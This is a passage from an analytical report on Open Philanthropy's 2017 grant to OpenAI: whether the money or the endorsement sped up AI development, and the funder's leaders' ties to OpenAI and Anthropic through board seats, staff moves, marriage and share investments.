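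According to a forum commenter who later quoted the exchange, Karnofsky said in 2022 that he had not signed a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI and did not know whether the company used them. This was two years before the terms became public. The 2024 post notes that he again confirmed he had not signed one. So his defence of the grant did not result from a contract that forbade him to criticise OpenAI. He may still owe the company confidentiality as a former director, which could explain why he told Patel that the board seat had brought benefits but did not name any.

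If the quotation is accurate, the reply is also evidence of how useful the board seat was. The post traces OpenAI's exit agreements back to at least 2017, the year Karnofsky joined the board to oversee safety and governance. Someone who worked at OpenAI that year wrote that the threat to take back shares came later and applied only to people employed after 2019, because the non-profit had no shares to give. Karnofsky was a director during both periods. A promise never to criticise a laboratory discourages former staff from warning the public about safety problems, so a director overseeing safety would have had good reason to object to it. Yet in 2022, after about four years on the board, he apparently did not know that such promises existed.

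One innocent explanation is that directors rarely read exit paperwork, and the agreements required anyone who signed to keep them secret. Critics have replied that once someone had raised the matter, Karnofsky could have asked his contacts at OpenAI or suggested that Toner, by then a board member, look into it. It is not publicly known whether he did either.

### Karnofsky after joining Anthropic

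By July 2025, Karnofsky worked at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, published that month, he defended Anthropic rather than the OpenAI grant, but his argument shows how he now thinks about helping a leading AI company in the hope of making AI safer.

He told Wiblin that the world would ideally develop AI much more slowly, and that humanity's handling of the technology deserved a score close to zero out of ten. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work, he said, progress would slow because some talented people would no longer contribute. But he expected the effect to be slight, since plenty of companies do not want to slow down and would take up the investment and much of the talent. Overall, he thought the world would be worse off, because only a company at the frontier can reduce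 risk in some ways, such as by working out safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy.

This goes further than the 2023 interview in one respect. Karnofsky said outright that people who join AI companies for the sake of safety make AI arrive somewhat sooner, and he argued that the benefits justify it. A critic can engage with this defence because he acknowledges the harm and gives a rough idea of its size.

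Karnofsky's defence of working at a frontier company in 2025 applies poorly to the 2017 grant, though. His estimate of a slight effect depends on there being many determined competitors, and when Open Philanthropy made the grant, it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best fitted its description of a leading laboratory. With fewer rivals ready to take up the money and staff, strengthening one of them could have affected the whole field's pace more. So even if his defence is right, it doesn't show that the grant was a good decision.

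He is married to Anthropic's president, has a large financial stake in the company through her, and said openly that people would rightly not see him as neutral wherever he worked. The same would now apply to anything he said about OpenAI, which competes directly with Anthropic. Praising the grant would protect his record at Open Philanthropy, and criticizing OpenAI would suit his employer. His best chance to give a verdict that others could take at face value was before he left Open Philanthropy.

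In this interview, Karnofsky also gave a clear account of the results of Open Philanthropy's grants for hen welfare, which he said was probably its most successful programme. He said grantees pressed companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, pledges spread from one company to the next, and companies had kept perhaps half of the pledges or more. Counting pledges is easier than tracing influence in a boardroom, but he has given no comparable account, even a tentative one, of what he did at OpenAI.

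### Moskovitz in October 2025

Moskovitz sounded less settled when he spoke to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, on 10 October 2025. In *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, Thompson asked whether running a company that needed to adopt AI quickly conflicted with being a leading donor to AI safety. Moskovitz thought that conflict was mostly superficial, but he raised a harder one himself, which was that he and his colleagues had been early donors to OpenAI and he was now an observer on Anthropic's board. He said that anyone who helps to create capabilities may also be helping to create dangerous ones.

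He said the worry also applied to research done purely for safety, such as interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside an AI model. He compared it to biology, where the same knowledge can be used to cure or to harm. He called the tension "super real" and said that he and his colleagues talked about it a lot and that he did not feel "super resolved" about it.

This is the most open admission of doubt that either man has made, and Moskovitz brought up OpenAI without being asked. But the admission is general. He did not say that he regretted the grant, that it had sped up AI, or what evidence would settle the matter for him. His earlier forum comments were about a narrower question, whether $30 million made much difference to a company that could have raised money elsewhere. Someone can believe that it made little difference and still be uneasy about supporting such companies,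 so he did not retract those comments in the interview.

Later in the conversation, Thompson suggested that fears about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first withheld in part, now looked quaint. Moskovitz disagreed. He did not think any researcher had feared that GPT-2 would take over the world. He said they would call it dangerous because releasing it accelerated the race, and he called it "the starting gun". Neither he nor Thompson connected this to Open Philanthropy's grant, but OpenAI developed and released GPT-2 during the three years the grant covered, while Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board. Because the money was general support, nobody can say that it paid for the model. But if the release did start a race, a review of the grant would have to examine it.

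Moskovitz also described how his own views had changed. Around the time of GPT-2, he thought that language models could not do mathematics and would never scale up into anything powerful. He had set down testable assumptions, later checked them, and found that he had been "totally wrong". This was a small retrospective review, reported in public, but it covered his forecasts about AI and not the grants he had funded.

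The admission matters for judging whether the grant was reasonable when it was made. A donor who doubts that a laboratory's methods will lead to powerful AI has little reason to worry about speeding them up. That might explain why acceleration did not trouble Moskovitz much at the time. But it can't explain the whole decision, since Open Philanthropy's staff recommended the grant because they thought OpenAI might help to build transformative AI. Moskovitz also told Thompson that, while running Asana, he sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but lacked the time to argue the point. He did not say whether they had disagreed about OpenAI.

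### How far the tone has shifted

Open Philanthropy's leaders have changed their views most on the speed of AI development, and Karnofsky and Moskovitz now share their critics' premise that it is too fast. In 2015 Open Philanthropy published a model suggesting that faster AI might well reduce the overall risk of catastrophe, and in 2017 it expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial even without the partnership. By 2023 Karnofsky was saying that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, and by 2025 he wanted the world to move much more slowly. Moskovitz told Thompson that he expected something "pretty bad" to happen because companies were moving too fast.

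Neither of them has publicly reassessed the grant in that light. If faster progress is harmful, then OpenAI's mainstream research counts at least partly as a harm, and the partnership has to have achieved more to make up for it. The grant may well still have been justified. Karnofsky believes he helped OpenAI at a formative time, and that help could be enough if someone could support the claim with examples.

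Berger has sounded more confident. He told Smith in 2026 that the early AI bets had aged well, but that could be true of the bets as a group even if one large grant did harm. The remark therefore doesn't show how he would rate the OpenAI grant by itself. Of the three, Moskovitz has so far made the most specific argument about whether the grant sped up OpenAI. His argument, made in forum comments, is about what OpenAI would have done without the money.

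## Does the argument that the money did not speed up OpenAI hold?

The argument holds up fairly well for the money, although it rests partly on the founders' pledges of up to $1 billion, which turned out to be weak support. It does not account for the grant's effect as an endorsement, which may have helped OpenAI attract people who were harder to replace than money.

### What Moskovitz argued

Moskovitz made his case in an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the board seat, before 20 April 2024 and probably in March 2023. A list of his comments ordered by date places these shortly after his remarks on Karnofsky's change of role in early 2023 and shortly before a complaint about an April Fools' Day post. None of them mentions Altman's dismissal in November 2023. If he did write in March 2023, he already knew how much competition ChatGPT had set off, which Karnofsky probably did not when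 he spoke to Patel.

After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz concluded that people who worried about the grant's harms had misunderstood its role. He thought they were assuming that Open Philanthropy had helped create OpenAI, and he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He also thought its first donors might have given more instead.

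He is plainly right that the grant did not create OpenAI. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, and Open Philanthropy did not announce its grant until March 2017.

Moskovitz thought the grant had basically no effect on speed, and only hoped that it had slowed acceleration. He did not explain how it might have, but his account of the alternative suggests that the grant may have let OpenAI put off creating a for-profit arm. A for-profit arm can raise far more than a charity can, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's in 2019. Delaying it would therefore also have delayed the large investments that pay for large models.

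### Worse terms and the price of a board seat

An anonymous commenter replied that most critics were not claiming that OpenAI would never have existed without the grant. They meant that it would have had less money, accepted worse terms from investors, or done something else it liked less than giving Open Philanthropy a board seat. Any of these could have slowed it down. The commenter also wondered why OpenAI would give up a seat if it had better ways of raising the same sum.

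Moskovitz answered that OpenAI gave up little by granting the board seat. He wrote that young organisations normally give seats to their major backers and want to be on good terms with them anyway. He remembered Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with "no worries if not", rather than an attempt to escape a bad deal elsewhere. When asked whether OpenAI would have found roughly equally good funding without Open Philanthropy, he said yes.

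His point about board seats is reasonable. Altman's manner is weaker evidence, because someone raising money has good reason to seem relaxed however much they need the money.

If OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, the grant money did little harm but also little good, and it gave Open Philanthropy little leverage. Open Philanthropy had expected general support to do good by itself, but on Moskovitz's account almost all the value of the $30 million has to come from the board seat and the relationship. That raises the question of whether Open Philanthropy could have had both for less.

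### How much of OpenAI's work the grant could pay for

According to an often-repeated figure, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. If so, its expenses that year totaled $31.6 million, and the whole grant would have covered a little over eleven months of them.

The tax filing, as listed by ProPublica, gives a somewhat lower total for 2017, $28.7 million. On that figure, $7.9 million would have been about 28% of expenses, and the $30 million grant would have covered about twelve and a half months. But OpenAI was growing fast and spent $51.5 million in 2018. At that rate, the grant would have lasted seven months.

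If the yearly payments of $10 million arrived on schedule, they covered about 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 19% in 2018. OpenAI's 2018 tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, shows that it began that year with $6.5 million in cash, less than seven weeks' spending at the 2018 rate. It also owed about $3 million to its own officers, directors or senior staff. Without the first $10 million, OpenAI would have run out of cash before the end of 2017 unless it had spent less or someone else had replaced the money.

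The last payment probably mattered least. By 2019 OpenAI had a for-profit arm that could sell shares to investors. The non-profit took in $33.6 million in contributions that year and reported only $3.3 million in expenses.

Paying for a year of OpenAI's work is also very different from bringing powerful AI forward by a year. If OpenAI had not received the grant and nobody had replaced any of it, the field would have lost about a year's output from one laboratory at its 2017 size, while Google and DeepMind carried on with much larger budgets.

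### Buying extra attempts

A second commenter objected that nobody at OpenAI in 2017 could predict which experiments would succeed. After an expensive failure, researchers have to decide whether to adjust the experiment and try again or give up on the approach, and the decision may depend on how much money is left. The grant might therefore have helped OpenAI achieve the success that persuaded Microsoft to invest. Without that success, OpenAI's for-profit arm would have been one more AI start-up competing for money.

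The commenter compared the research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive model. The chance of at least one win in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, its chance of a win is 63%, and 30 more draws raise it to 73%. If it could already afford 1,000, its chance is above 99.99%, and 30 more add about a thousandth of a percentage point. The commenter accepted that the effect must be small if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million.

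These figures assume that nobody would have replaced the grant. If other donors would have supplied $24 million of the $30 million in the first case, OpenAI would have had 124 draws without Open Philanthropy and 130 with it, and the grant would have raised its chance of a win from 71% to 73%. The urn model is therefore compatible with Moskovitz's argument, because it roughly estimates how much an extra $30 million might matter, and he argued that most of the money would not have been extra.

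Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. To replace the grant, he wrote, OpenAI only needed to raise another $30 million when its money ran low, at whatever price investors would pay. A much smaller success than a model impressive enough to attract $1 billion would have been enough for that. He had seen this happen as a board member of Vicarious, an AI company that was purely a research laboratory for most of its life. Investors there put in money because someone got excited about the story and because the company reached smaller milestones. When Vicarious later earned a little revenue from robotics, investors valued it less.

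Moskovitz's answer is good on fundraising, because the urn has only wins and blanks, while real investors also pay for partial progress, as he had seen. But Vicarious is only one company, and it kept finding investors. The board of a laboratory that found none would have seen something different. His answer also doesn't address the failed experiment. A laboratory that can always raise $30 million eventually may still drop a promising approach when money is short, and if that approach would have worked, the delay could last longer than the shortage.

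### Would someone else have paid?

Moskovitz added that OpenAI could "in theory" have drawn on up to $1 billion from its original funders, including Musk. Most of that money never came. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

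Musk later testified that he gave about $38 million, Bloomberg Government reported. That is even less than OpenAI's figure, though OpenAI had a motive to understate his donations during the lawsuit. The tax filings also agree with the total, listing contributions from 2016 to 2020 that add up to $133 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore between a fifth and a quarter of what the non-profit raised in those years. In the urn model, OpenAI is thus much closer to the laboratory with 100 draws than to the one with 1,000.

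Musk's support also ended at a bad time for anyone relying on it. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, he gave from December 2015 to May 2017, stopping two months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. His money manager testified that he had paid $5 million a quarter for about a year, Courthouse News reported. So OpenAI was losing about $20 million a year from Musk just as it gained $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI says Musk withheld money during negotiations over a for-profit company, despite promising to cover any shortfall.

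Other donors did step in. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs while Musk was withholding money. YC Org, a non-profit linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave $16.0 million in 2017, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI*, though some of this may have come from donors already mentioned. Total contributions rose from $33.2 million in 2017 to $49.9 million in 2018, after Musk had left.

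This is better evidence for Moskovitz's conclusion than the $1 billion pledge. OpenAI lost Musk, its biggest backer, and raised more the following year, which suggests that it could have managed without Open Philanthropy too. But part of the 2018 total was Open Philanthropy's own money, and its support may have made OpenAI seem a safer choice to some of the other donors. Losing Musk and Open Philanthropy in the same year would also have been harder than losing either alone.

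OpenAI's internal discussions fit his expectation that it would have set up a for-profit arm earlier. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* describes Brockman and Sutskever in 2017 as preferring a for-profit company but open to staying a non-profit if it could raise enough money. With less money from donors, they would have had more reason to press for a for-profit company.

It is less clear that they would have got the same company a year or so early. The 2017 negotiations broke down because the other founders would not give Musk absolute control. He had asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the chief executive role, and he later suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla. Moskovitz did not mention these negotiations. A poorer OpenAI would have been less able to refuse Musk that autumn, so the grant may have helped it stay independent. Nobody can say whether an OpenAI run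 by Musk would have moved faster or slower.

The money is unlikely to have had a large effect. OpenAI needed $30 million, but it had a strong research staff and founders with rich friends, and it replaced a bigger donor within a year. A fair guess is that going without the grant would have delayed one laboratory by some months at most. The evidence is too thin to show that the grant slowed anything, which was Moskovitz's hope.

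### The endorsement

Another rich donor could have supplied the same dollars, but hardly anyone could have supplied the same approval.

In the discussion that Remmelt started, Greenblatt agreed with Moskovitz that the speed-up from the money was relatively tiny. He thought the staff mattered far more, and his guess of six months to three years was about them. So although Greenblatt thought the grant was perhaps Open Philanthropy's best, he saw its main possible harm in the staff's effect, which Moskovitz's argument does not cover.

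Laing, who had been arguing against Greenblatt, found the estimate surprising. He would not have expected having these people in the jobs, rather than others, to make so much difference. Moskovitz asked the same question about the money. If a safety-minded researcher had turned OpenAI down, OpenAI would have hired somebody else, so the speed-up is only the difference between what the two would have contributed. For that difference to add up to months or years, the researchers must have been exceptionally good or had ideas their replacements would have lacked.

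That is more believable in a small organisation than a large one. OpenAI's 2018 tax return lists 113 employees, so a few outstanding people could have changed its direction. Dario Amodei, its research director, was one of the best paid. But he and Christiano already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so the endorsement cannot have drawn them there. It could have influenced later recruits, or made it easier for Amodei and Christiano to stay. The endorsement was also not the only influence. Remmelt's list of indirect support for AI laboratories includes the job recommendations of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that many of the same people followed.

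Some critics add that the endorsement discouraged criticism of OpenAI. People who depended on Open Philanthropy for grants or looked to it for guidance may have been slower to oppose a laboratory it had backed. If so, OpenAI faced less public pressure than it would have after a donation from an ordinary investor, though there is no good way to measure how much less.

The endorsement could also have done good, and Greenblatt thought it probably had. Another reader argued that the grant had already proved worthwhile, since OpenAI had just announced that it would spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. Will Aldred, a forum user, later pointed out that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured at the time of the announcement, and that the computing power used to train models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate,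 a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the alignment work in May 2024. It is also unclear whether the grant had anything to do with the announcement, which came about two years after Karnofsky left the board.

Moskovitz did not discuss recruitment in the thread, which is understandable because he was answering questions about money. His conclusion that the money added no acceleration therefore covers only part of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI.

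### What records would settle the matter

The messages that Moskovitz reread would be the best place to start. They may show whether other donors were ready to pay in 2016 and early 2017, how Altman described OpenAI's finances, and whether anyone at Open Philanthropy asked what OpenAI would do without the grant. Messages from 2016 cannot show how the break with Musk changed things a year later, so OpenAI's 2017 budgets and cash forecasts would also be useful, especially any that list the hires or experiments it would have cut. Karnofsky was on the board at the time and may have seen them. The lawsuit has already made public some of the founders' private notes from that year.

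A list of payments with dates would help as well. The 2018 tax return in Civic Intelligence mentions a $20 million contribution that an unnamed donor pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. Open Philanthropy's grant had the same amount left after the first $10 million, though only half of that was due in 2018 under the published schedule. The match may be a coincidence, and Open Philanthropy could easily say whether it was the donor. If it was, its money reached OpenAI sooner than announced and made up 40% of that year's contributions, which would make the grant more important to OpenAI at a critical time.

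Financial records cannot measure the effect of Open Philanthropy's endorsement. But few enough people joined OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 that someone could ask them whether the endorsement influenced their decision and where they would otherwise have worked. Their memories will be imperfect, and some may be reluctant to say that they helped speed up AI.

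## What has it said about advisers, staff and grantees who went to AI companies?

Open Philanthropy and its successor have been fairly open about who is tied to which AI company, but have published very little about the results of those ties. The funder had very different amounts of control over the people who moved from its circle to the companies, though critics often treat them as one group. It chose its own advisers, but it couldn't stop employees from resigning, and the people whose training it funded picked their own jobs. Its main donor bought shares in Anthropic as a private investor.

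### Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano

Amodei, one of the two advisers named in the 2017 disclosure, started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cites former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Amodei and Altman.

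Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. A forum commenter recalled that the center avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest, although it did receive some in 2022. Only one of the two advisers, Amodei, created a new competitor at the frontier of AI, so advising Open Philanthropy evidently didn't push people towards founding companies. The complaint about Amodei has to be that his connection to Open Philanthropy made Anthropic easier to start.

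Some evidence supports that. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Open Philanthropy was a leading funder of the AI safety community, and Berger told Smith that it also funds "a lot of the EA infrastructure". But Amodei had been OpenAI's research director and could probably have hired good people without a philanthropist's help.

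Open Philanthropy disclosed its relationship with Amodei, an adviser, in 2017 but did not discuss it again after he became the head of a leading AI company. It does not seem to have published anything on what he advised, when he stopped, or whether its backing helped Anthropic recruit.

### Karnofsky's departures

Karnofsky explained his own move in much more detail. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. In a forum post on the day he left, he wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking, but that confusion about his role was a significant problem because he had once overseen it. He wanted to get away from the power of giving out money. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his part in funding decisions were clearer, especially as he was married to the president of a major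 AI company. He would stay on its board, at least for the time being.

Karnofsky's announcement is one of the few cases in which someone at the funder publicly linked a change of role to a tie with an AI company. But it came late, since Anthropic had existed since 2021 and Karnofsky was co-chief executive until 2023. He did not describe in the announcement how Open Philanthropy had handled its AI grants in between.

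In his reply, Moskovitz thanked Karnofsky, and also thanked Daniela Amodei for luring him to San Francisco for their first meeting. He wrote that other advisers probably would not have mentioned AI or farm animal welfare to the couple. The same few friendships therefore led to both the funder's work on AI risk and its conflicts of interest.

Another commenter thought the conflict might be more alarming in a job that influenced national policy. The commenter guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten or so people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as selling shares.

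Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares. It was her decision, he wrote, and the shares carried voting rights that affected how Anthropic was governed. He also didn't think selling would help much, since he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, even if she owned no shares. He said the conflict "isn't going away" and that readers would have to decide how to weigh it. He pointed out that the new job gave him no authority over grants and that he had said publicly he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him. He believed almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all.

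His point about impartiality is fair, but the amount of money still matters, and it is now very large. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. If the founders hold equal stakes, each had about $20 billion and has promised $16 billion of it. Keeping that promise would greatly reduce the family's private gain, but it would still leave them with billions and a charitable reason to hope that the share price stays high.

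Karnofsky's claim that his work would tend to lower the value of the shares was easier to accept while he was at Carnegie. There he planned to promote a system in which AI companies would look for early signs of dangerous capabilities, commit in advance to having protections ready, and pause if the protections weren't ready. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and later led the development of a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models become more capable. Transformer reported that after Anthropic released the new version in February 2026, he argued for approaches that help companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". Critics called this motivated reasoning.

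He may have changed his emphasis because he learned that companies won't keep a promise to pause while their competitors carry on, which would be a respectable reason. But one would also expect the same change from someone whose employer and family benefit from moving fast, and outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart.

Carnegie had appealed to Karnofsky partly because it was well outside his usual network. That also changed when Anthropic later announced that Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, was joining its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Karnofsky had praised Cuéllar for taking AI risks seriously, but there is no sign that he was involved in the appointment.

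Other staff have made similar moves. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had "hired away" Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. Trefethen's job is philanthropy, so it would be misleading to count it as helping to build more powerful models. Berger cited it as an example of how much the two organisations' interests overlap, and did not discuss whether such moves affect the funder's independence.

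### How the funder handles personal ties

Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its team members have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. It argues that these ties give staff useful knowledge but also create conflicts. The published page summarises an internal policy. Open Philanthropy's earlier summary had sections on how staff disclose and resolve conflicts, conflicts in grant investigations, and personal financial investments.

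Rules like these help the organisation manage its staff, but outsiders can't check a particular decision without knowing who had a tie and who stepped aside. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* provides more of this information. It names two charity leaders who, as Anthropic trustees, help choose some of the company's directors, and it reports that Daniela Amodei recuses herself from GiveWell board decisions about them or their charities. Open Philanthropy also named individuals for the OpenAI grant in 2017. A similar list covering its AI grants since 2021 would answer many of the questions people still ask about Karnofsky.

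### Where the people it trained went to work

In the winter of 2024–25, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, wrote a forum post to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its AI grants. He said that because so much about AI risk is uncertain, most of the money had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge rather than to advocating specific measures. If so, the later careers of the people it supported are among the programme's main results.

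Coefficient Giving has given few public figures on those careers. MATS reports a figure of over 80% for its alumni, but this does not separate companies from other employers, and Berger gave no number when mentioning alumni at the biggest companies. Neither the figure nor the remark covers the many other fellowships and grants.

The publication Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. Three of them were recruiters, so Anthropic evidently expected to find people worth hiring there. But conference attendance can't show how many employees the funder had supported, or how they came to join the company.

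Open Philanthropy also paid for career advice. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) disclosed that it was the largest financial supporter of their employer, 80,000 Hours, which has recommended jobs at AI laboratories. Open Philanthropy's influence on who works at these companies therefore extends beyond the people it trained directly, and this indirect influence would be much harder to measure.

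A count by employer would be a useful start, though it would not settle whether the moves were good. Suppose a programmer who would have joined an AI company anyway takes a fellowship first, and then spends her career testing models for dangerous abilities instead of making them faster. That is a clear gain for safety. Another fellow might have studied the same problems at a university, but joins a company and makes its models better at following instructions, which also improves its product. A statistic that counts both as working in AI safety would not show this difference.

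Berger has described a different career path he would like to see. He told Smith that governments had struggled to keep staff at their AI safety institutes, and that people who gained expertise at philanthropically funded organisations could later work for regulators. He gave no figures for how many have done so.

### The case for working inside an AI company

In the July 2023 interview with Wiblin, after reminding listeners that he was married to Anthropic's president, Karnofsky argued that a successful and careful AI company could spend its earnings on safety research using the most advanced models. It would have influence over regulation and could make concern about AI risk more respectable. It would also employ people with the skills to work out whether a model is dangerous, and newcomers could learn a lot there. In the long run, he thought, it would matter a great deal who had very powerful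 AI first, because one company might immediately use it to make the next systems safer while another might use it only to race ahead.

He was just as clear that a company chasing profit and speed could do harm, by taking up money and expertise that someone else could have used better and by leaving everyone less time to understand what is happening. He did not want anyone to think he was recommending that people start AI laboratories. He also admitted that a company has to put some weight on commercial success, or it won't be important enough to do any of the good he described. His case therefore depends on how a company balances commercial success with doing that good, which he called really hard to judge.

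Moskovitz has pointed to another possible harm, perhaps unintentionally, by telling Stratechery that all the labs were using Anthropic to write code, which he called "really crazy". If Anthropic's tools help its competitors work faster, safety-minded people who make Anthropic successful are also speeding up companies they consider less careful. Even a researcher who works only on safety could contribute by making the tools reliable enough for others to depend on.

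On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Dario Amodei defended the company's speed by comparing it to a driver who has been going at 60 miles an hour and can suddenly go at 200 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). He said Anthropic might choose 90 and put the rest of its new ability into building the model properly. People who expect other companies to go at 200 whatever Anthropic does will see 90 as restraint, while those who thought 60 was already too fast will see it as acceleration. People who join Anthropic for safety reasons have to believe that their work to keep the speed down to 90, or to make 90 safer, outweighs their help in getting the company there.

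Some insiders no longer believe it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On the day of the debut, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Coxon's case can support either side, because he evidently decided that he could not change enough from within, but reporters around the world covered his warning because he had worked there.

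The company's size also matters. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and at that time a few dozen like-minded people could set its direction. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Former staff and others told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and wanted to get companies to compete on safety. Even if so, an extra safety researcher who joins now probably has much less influence than one who joined in 2021, so the early record is a poor guide to the value of sending more people.

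### Money for critics of the companies

Muehlhauser's post contained the strongest criticism of AI companies from anyone at Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the leading companies were creating enormous risks to humanity with inadequate precautions, that people should criticise reckless behaviour, and that whistleblowers should be celebrated and protected. He added that several grantees and many of their senior staff regularly criticised the companies, though he thought this was still too rare. Groups funded on Open Philanthropy's recommendation often proposed regulation that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

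Some readers doubted that such criticism was common, so Muehlhauser posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. It had 32 links, mostly to short posts on X, six of them by Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI. Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, meaning that his colleague had gathered whatever examples were easy to find.

A reader soon questioned some of the names. Two of the critics, Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel, wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and the reader didn't think Open Philanthropy had ever funded it. Muehlhauser checked and agreed that including them was a mistake. The reader also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, but accepted his inclusion after Muehlhauser pointed to earlier funding.

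The correction was prompt and open, and it left most of the list intact. But the list lost one of its most important critics, Piper, the journalist who had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. The remaining examples are good evidence that grantees could criticise AI companies without being cut off. They can't show how often grantees did so, or whether they were as hard on Anthropic as on OpenAI.

Muehlhauser also acknowledged that some organisations may prefer money from funders without Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' past or present connections to AI companies. His team tried to help by advising more than 20 other donors. A critic replied that this was less of an alternative than it sounded, because Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said that was untrue, particularly for his own team, and the critic conceded that the share could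 be substantially lower in AI governance. Organisations that wanted to avoid these connections may therefore have had other funders to approach in AI governance, but perhaps not in other fields.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has made the more serious accusation that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests and does not fund her organisation for that reason, according to Transformer. Muehlhauser had already warned in his post that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy turned someone down were wrong. Coefficient Giving may simply disagree with the campaign. Moskovitz told Stratechery that only a particular subgroup of effective altruists wanted a pause and that he had not signed the letter calling for one. But he has also invested in Anthropic, so outsiders cannot rule out a financial motive.

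### Moskovitz as an investor in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, as did Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds AI safety work. Moskovitz doesn't seem to have explained his decision at length in public, but Tallinn has explained his in replies to a critic on the forum LessWrong. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz had in practice acted similarly.

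Tallinn argued that refusing to invest would not have stopped Anthropic, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thought Anthropic could have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but its founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to dominate their early strategy. He also argued that profits from the shares would let him give more to safety work, and that they would be largest if AI advanced quickly, which is when he thought the money would be needed most.

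Moskovitz had defended the OpenAI grant in much the same way, and his argument also addresses the money but not the endorsement. Tallinn conceded that trusted names among the investors might have helped Anthropic make its first hires, though he wasn't sure. He said the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest partly for that reason. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

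The critic wrote that Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest. If so, Karnofsky gave that advice while married to one of Anthropic's founders and running the organisation that guided Moskovitz's giving. This would be the most direct overlap between the funder's leadership and an AI company's finances. Moskovitz surely knew about the marriage and, as an experienced investor, could judge the advice for himself, but neither man seems to have publicly explained how they handled the overlap.

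By late 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna had given up the chance to profit personally from at least part of their investment in Anthropic. They had moved a $500 million stake into a non-profit vehicle that would reinvest the returns, according to Coacci (2025), *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, which named neither the vehicle nor the date of the transfer. Good Ventures, in *Governance*, says it is associated with other entities that make grants and investments for its mission, but doesn't list them. Its board consists of Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at ICONIQ Capital, which led a large Anthropic funding round in September 2025.

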